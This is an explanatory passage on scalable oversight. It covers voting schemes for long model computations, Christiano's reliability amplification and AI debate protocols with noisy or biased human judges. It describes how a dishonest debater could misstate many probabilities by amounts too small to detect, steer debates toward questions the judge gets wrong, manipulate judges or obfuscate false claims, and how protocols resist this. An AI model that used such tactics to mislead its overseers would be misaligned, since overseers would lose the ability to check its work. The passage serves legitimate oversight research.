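Pushkin and Abbé consider this a possible limitation of MAKER and say it is unclear whether rejecting suspicious answers would help. Their examples suggest that it might. The typical error on the hardest steps was to drop one piece from a long row of identical pieces, which leaves a board of the wrong length. Counting the pieces would catch this error, much as MAKER checks that each disk appears exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé didn't test such a check, so their experiment shows only that voting fails without one.

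Their own remedy, LEAD, asks the model related questions when the calls for a step disagree. It asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, discards forecasts that contradict a move already made, and takes a vote among the rest. This can help because the same step may be easier to reach from an earlier position. On the hardest step for n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50 per cent of the time when it started at that step, 74 per cent when it started one move earlier and 100 per cent when it started two or three moves earlier.

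For o4-mini, LEAD raised the success rate from 16 to 56 per cent at n = 12 and from zero to 76 per cent at n = 13. At n = 13 it used nearly five times as many tokens as the simple vote. LEAD detects hard steps by disagreement among the answers, so it may miss a step where the same error persists. At n = 17, 17 calls to GPT-5.2 agreed on a wrong answer so often that the system would almost never have solved the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to use 70 answers per step instead, which gave a success rate of 80 per cent.

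### Christiano's reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a more general version of the problem in 2016. He wanted a way to build a capable and trustworthy agent by combining many decisions of a weaker one, training a fast agent to imitate the combination, and repeating the process. If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being bad and a single bad decision spoils the result, a combination of ten is bad almost 10 per cent of the time. After another round or two, failure is nearly certain.

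Reliability amplification is his name for a step that would bring the failure rate back down. Suppose a random draw of the agent is well-intentioned with probability 1 − e and adversarial with probability e. The procedure draws three agents independently and lets them discuss the problem. Each agent then proposes an action and votes for all the proposals it approves of. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

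Two or more of the three agents are bad with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is about 0.03 per cent for e = 1 per cent. Exactly one is bad much more often, with probability nearly 3e, so the outcome mostly depends on that case. If the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the failure rate is still about e. If they always recognize a bad proposal, the procedure can fail only when two or more agents are bad, so the failure rate is at most about 3e². If the bad proposal wins one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3e, and repeating the procedure might reduce it further.

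Reducing the failure rate from e to the order of e² could offset the growth in errors if e is small enough at the start. If each round multiplies the failure rate by ten, to 10e, and the vote then reduces a rate of x to 3x², the result is 300e², which is below e only if e is below about one in 300. The vote also takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so each round has to add more capability than the agents lose by voting.

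MAKER votes by counting identical answers, but Christiano's agents may face questions with many good answers. In his example, an agent chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that chose different good answers cannot agree with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can reduce the error below 1 per cent. Christiano relies on good agents to recognize and approve good answers other than their own, whereas a pseudodeterministic algorithm makes most runs return the same answer.

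Agreement is harder when agents must make a sequence of decisions. Three good agents may each propose a sensible opening move based on a different plan. Choosing one of the moves commits the group to a plan that only one agent fully understands, and if that agent later fails, the others can't continue. The agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. This problem doesn't arise in MAKER, because every call receives the same plan in its prompt.

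The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. The chance that at least one of the three is bad is about 3e, compared with e for a single agent. If the bad agent is much more capable than the others, it may be able to persuade them or propose something harmful without their detecting it.

The proposal also assumes that failure depends on which agent is drawn and not on the question, so that every question has the same small failure probability e. A commenter objected that on questions where the agent usually fails, voting makes failure more likely.

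The reply is that such questions are a separate problem, which Christiano calls security amplification. It aims to make inputs with a high failure probability rarer, or harder for an adversary to find. The commenter accepted this distinction but asked where failures unrelated to the input would come from. If the agent only receives inputs simple enough to be safe, it isn't clear why it would sometimes behave badly at random. Sampling does cause some random errors in language models, but o4-mini's errors on the hardest checkers positions are tied to the input, since they recur in most samples.

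## Debate protocols with a noisy human judge

Voting at every step protects a long computation from errors, but it takes several calls per step. AI debate checks only one step and relies on a second AI system to find a wrong one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. Two systems argue over an answer until they narrow their disagreement to something small enough for a human judge to decide.

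A debate is an interactive proof in which one prover, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, disputes it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers computations of T steps, some of which require a human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is acceptable.

If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the verifier needs to check only one step. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks that step, asking the judge if necessary. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and an honest Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If every step is right, there is no wrong step for Bob to name. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a general measure of how much checking is needed, the smallest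 number of bits of the debate that a verifier has to read to decide correctly.

The competition between the provers is essential because the strongest theorems about single-prover proofs require a precise description of the whole computation. These theorems fail in general when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgment.

### The protocol for a judge who answers at random

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model the judge as an oracle that answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. Alice now claims the computation would return yes with probability at least 2/3, while Bob says the probability is at most 1/3. They go through the computation together, and each step works as follows.

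1. Alice states the probability p that this step's result is yes, given the results so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part.
3. If the total is at most p, the result of the step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that p is wrong. The verifier then asks the judge this step's question r times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to p, and otherwise Bob wins.

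If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

Suppose Alice states p = 0.75 and the debaters' two numbers are 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 1.1, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.1, which is below p, so the result is yes. The total is uniformly random as long as at least one debater's number is. A dishonest debater therefore can't choose the results, and Alice can influence them only by misstating p.

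Both debaters have to predict how people would answer, and an honest debater does so for every step. The verifier asks real people only when Bob stops the debate, and then only about one question.

### How small shifts add up

Bob can challenge only one step, so a dishonest Alice might misstate every probability by an amount too small to detect. Suppose the computation accepts a 1,000-clause contract only if the judge approves every clause. If the judge approves each one with probability 0.9989, the computation accepts the contract with probability 0.9989^1000, or 0.333. If Alice overstates each probability by 0.0007, as 0.9996, the acceptance probability appears to be 0.670, which changes the answer from no to yes.

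The K-Lipschitz condition limits this effect. If each of the judge's probabilities changes by at most u, the probability that the computation returns yes changes by at most Ku. K depends on how the computation uses the judge's answers.

- For the contract with 1,000 clauses that all need approval, K is in the hundreds.
- For a majority vote over 999 clauses, K is at most about 25, or 0.8√T.
- If the computation picks one clause at random and returns the judge's verdict on it, K is 1, because the final probability is the average over the clauses.

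The protocol sets a precision parameter d to 150K, rounded up. In step 4, "close enough" means within 1/(4d). An honest Bob almost always catches a misstatement of 1/d or more. Smaller misstatements can change the final probability by at most K/d, or 1/150, even if Alice makes one at every step. Allowing for sampling errors as well, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5.

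The number of questions to the judge is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T. Running the whole computation takes at most T questions, so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T. It therefore doesn't help with a close majority vote over separate questions, but it can save a lot of work when K stays constant as the computation gets longer.

### How many judgments the verifier needs

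The number r comes from the Chernoff bound. To estimate a probability to within s, with a 2 per cent chance of missing by more, it is enough to take

r = ln(100) / (2s²).

A precision of five percentage points takes 922 judgments, and one point takes 23,026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use r = 192d² ln(100), which for K = 1 and d = 150 is about 19.9 million judgments of a single question. Their proof uses a weaker form of the Chernoff bound, and Hoeffding's form would reduce this to 3.3 million. Neither number is practical, but the theorem is about how the number of judgments grows with the length of the computation, and a computation a thousand times longer would need no more judgments.

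Repetition is also needed because an honest debater may win only 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote over many debates makes the verdict reliable, and 691 debates give an error of one in a million. As with sequential repetition, this works even if the opponent remembers the earlier debates.

### What repeated judgments measure

The calculation of r assumes that repeated judgments are independent. One person who answers the same question 922 times will remember the first answer, so the judgments have to come from different people. These people may still have had the same training or read the same guidelines, which can make their judgments correlated. At a correlation of only 0.01, 922 judgments estimate the true share as precisely as 90 independent ones. For a true share of 75 per cent, the standard deviation of the estimate then rises from 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, and the estimate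 is often off by more than five points.

The protocol also assumes that the average judgment is the right standard. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and states that a person would find a flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob stops the debate, and she wins if about three-quarters of the raters agree with her. If the study is sound but three-quarters of people would see a flaw in it, Alice still wins, and adding raters makes her win more certain. Repetition removes noise from the judgments but not bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a judge who is wrong on some questions as an open problem.

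### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate such errors without knowing where they are. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The proposal assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction e of questions. Bob may choose a set of questions no larger than this fraction and replace the judge's answer with his own whenever the debate reaches one of them.

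Suppose Alice defends a false claim and could win only because of the judge's errors. An honest Bob can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with a perfect judge, and Alice loses. Bob must be able to find the errors for this to work, and Irving's analysis assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size.

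The drawback is that some true claims become impossible to defend. If a claim depends on 100 points that must all be true, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one. If a claim needs support from a majority of 99 pieces of evidence and 80 support it, he has to overwrite 31.

The fraction e of questions that the judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. A judge who is wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask could still be wrong in most debates. Debaters choose their questions, and training rewards them for winning, so they may learn to steer towards the ones the judge gets wrong. The self-corrector for linear functions avoids this problem by drawing its queries at random, but the questions in a debate have to follow the argument. Measuring e over the questions that trained debaters reach would match the debate better. But those questions may be unlike anything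 people normally judge, and Irving notes that a low error rate on them would still be an assumption.

Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down, so Irving saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. The verifier can ask Cliff whether a given question belongs to the set, and resets him after each answer so that the set can't change. Before the debate, the verifier also samples random questions to check that Cliff places no more than a fraction e of them in the set. The weakness is that Cliff has to work out in advance which answers Bob will need to overwrite.

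### Can anyone measure the judge's error rate?

Wei Dai, who has long taken part in discussions of AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone could check a value of e by experiment. Many important questions have no record of right answers to compare with the judge's. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. In his analogy, the judge is an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The oracle answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all.

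Irving gave two replies to the question of measurement. The first is that, in some cases, a larger team with more expertise and time gives more accurate answers, and comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers provides some information about e. That requires knowing the distribution of questions, which Irving concedes is hard, and it can't reveal errors that the experts share with the judge. The second reply is to raise e until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible while keeping the debates useful, but it doesn't show that the judge's real error rate is below e.

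Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Mistakes due to fatigue may be mostly random, but a dishonest debater can use manipulation to push the judge's errors in the direction it wants.

### Experiments on confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognize an AI system's mistakes when they know it is usually right. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each had two possible answers, and few participants knew the subjects. The systems were OpenAI models from 2023, which were right on 75 per cent of the questions.

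In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model. Their accuracy rose from about 56 to 71 per cent, still below the model's 75 per cent. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

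The second study gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

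Adding judges would average out differences between people but not between questions, and the questions differed much more. The log-odds that people gave to the right answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 across questions and 0.29 across participants. Seeing the same AI answer may also make people's errors more alike, which would reduce the benefit of adding judges. A separate group of ten people who worked without any AI answer had the same average accuracy as the main groups, 73 per cent, but their individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with four to six in the main groups. This group was small, however, and people weren't randomly assigned to it.

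Neither study tested a full debate, in which the judge would rule on one narrow question. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They also warn that a judge who can guess what the AI believes may be biased even without seeing its answer. On Irving's first reply, the experiments suggest that extra research time alone doesn't make judges a reliable standard, although teams of experts might do better.

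### Combining correlated evidence

Even a judge who is right about every small question may draw the wrong overall conclusion from the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to let AI systems do most of the research on whether the next system is safe. Such research ends in a risk estimate based on many studies. The studies may share assumptions and methods, their AI authors share training data, and their human reviewers share biases.

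Suppose ten safety studies would each miss a dangerous system with probability 0.3. If they err independently, all ten miss it about six times in a million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the probability that all ten miss the system is at least 5 per cent. The same calculation applies to a program that sometimes gives all its runs the same random bits.

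Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle this. Debate typically breaks a claim into parts that deductively imply it, whereas here each part is a probability and the dependence between the parts is unknown. Measuring the correlation of every pair wouldn't be enough, as the pairwise independent runs showed. Training makes the problem worse, because if it rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers don't notice. Irving worries about the same kind of steering in debates.

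### Protocols that penalize fragile arguments

Debate has a further weakness if both sides have limited computing power. A dishonest Alice can split a false claim into many sub-claims so that Bob can't tell which is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a protocol in which Bob assigns each sub-claim a probability instead of having to find the false one, and Alice chooses one of his estimates to dispute. An honest Alice can rely on this protocol only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion, but an honest Bob can defeat a false argument even without stability.

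*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that errors in just a few of them would overturn the conclusion. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob checks a random paper from her two-thirds, so he finds a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If Alice instead says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol doesn't allow her to argue this way.

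The general rule gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1. The smallest sum of weights that achieves this is called the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false answers form one of these sets, so he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4.

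If the debate goes through d levels of sub-claims, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice is never caught, so a single catch is enough under the one-sided rule. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob's probability of a catch is at least 1/64, and the probability that 878 debates all miss a false claim is less than one in a million. If each claim has 99 parts, checking every sub-claim would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments.

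Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual claim, whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over claims, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

But the new protocol assumes a judge who makes no errors. If the judge wrongly rejects a true sub-claim 1 per cent of the time, an honest Alice will almost certainly lose at least one of the 878 debates. Asking the judge several times about each sub-claim would correct random errors but not persistent ones, and a dishonest Bob who knew of a persistent error could lead the debate to it.

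Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least this many queries, up to constant factors. Using fewer would require some known structure in the judgments. They mention work by Chen and colleagues on oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the property that makes self-correction possible for the permanent. There is no evidence that human judgments have this kind of structure.
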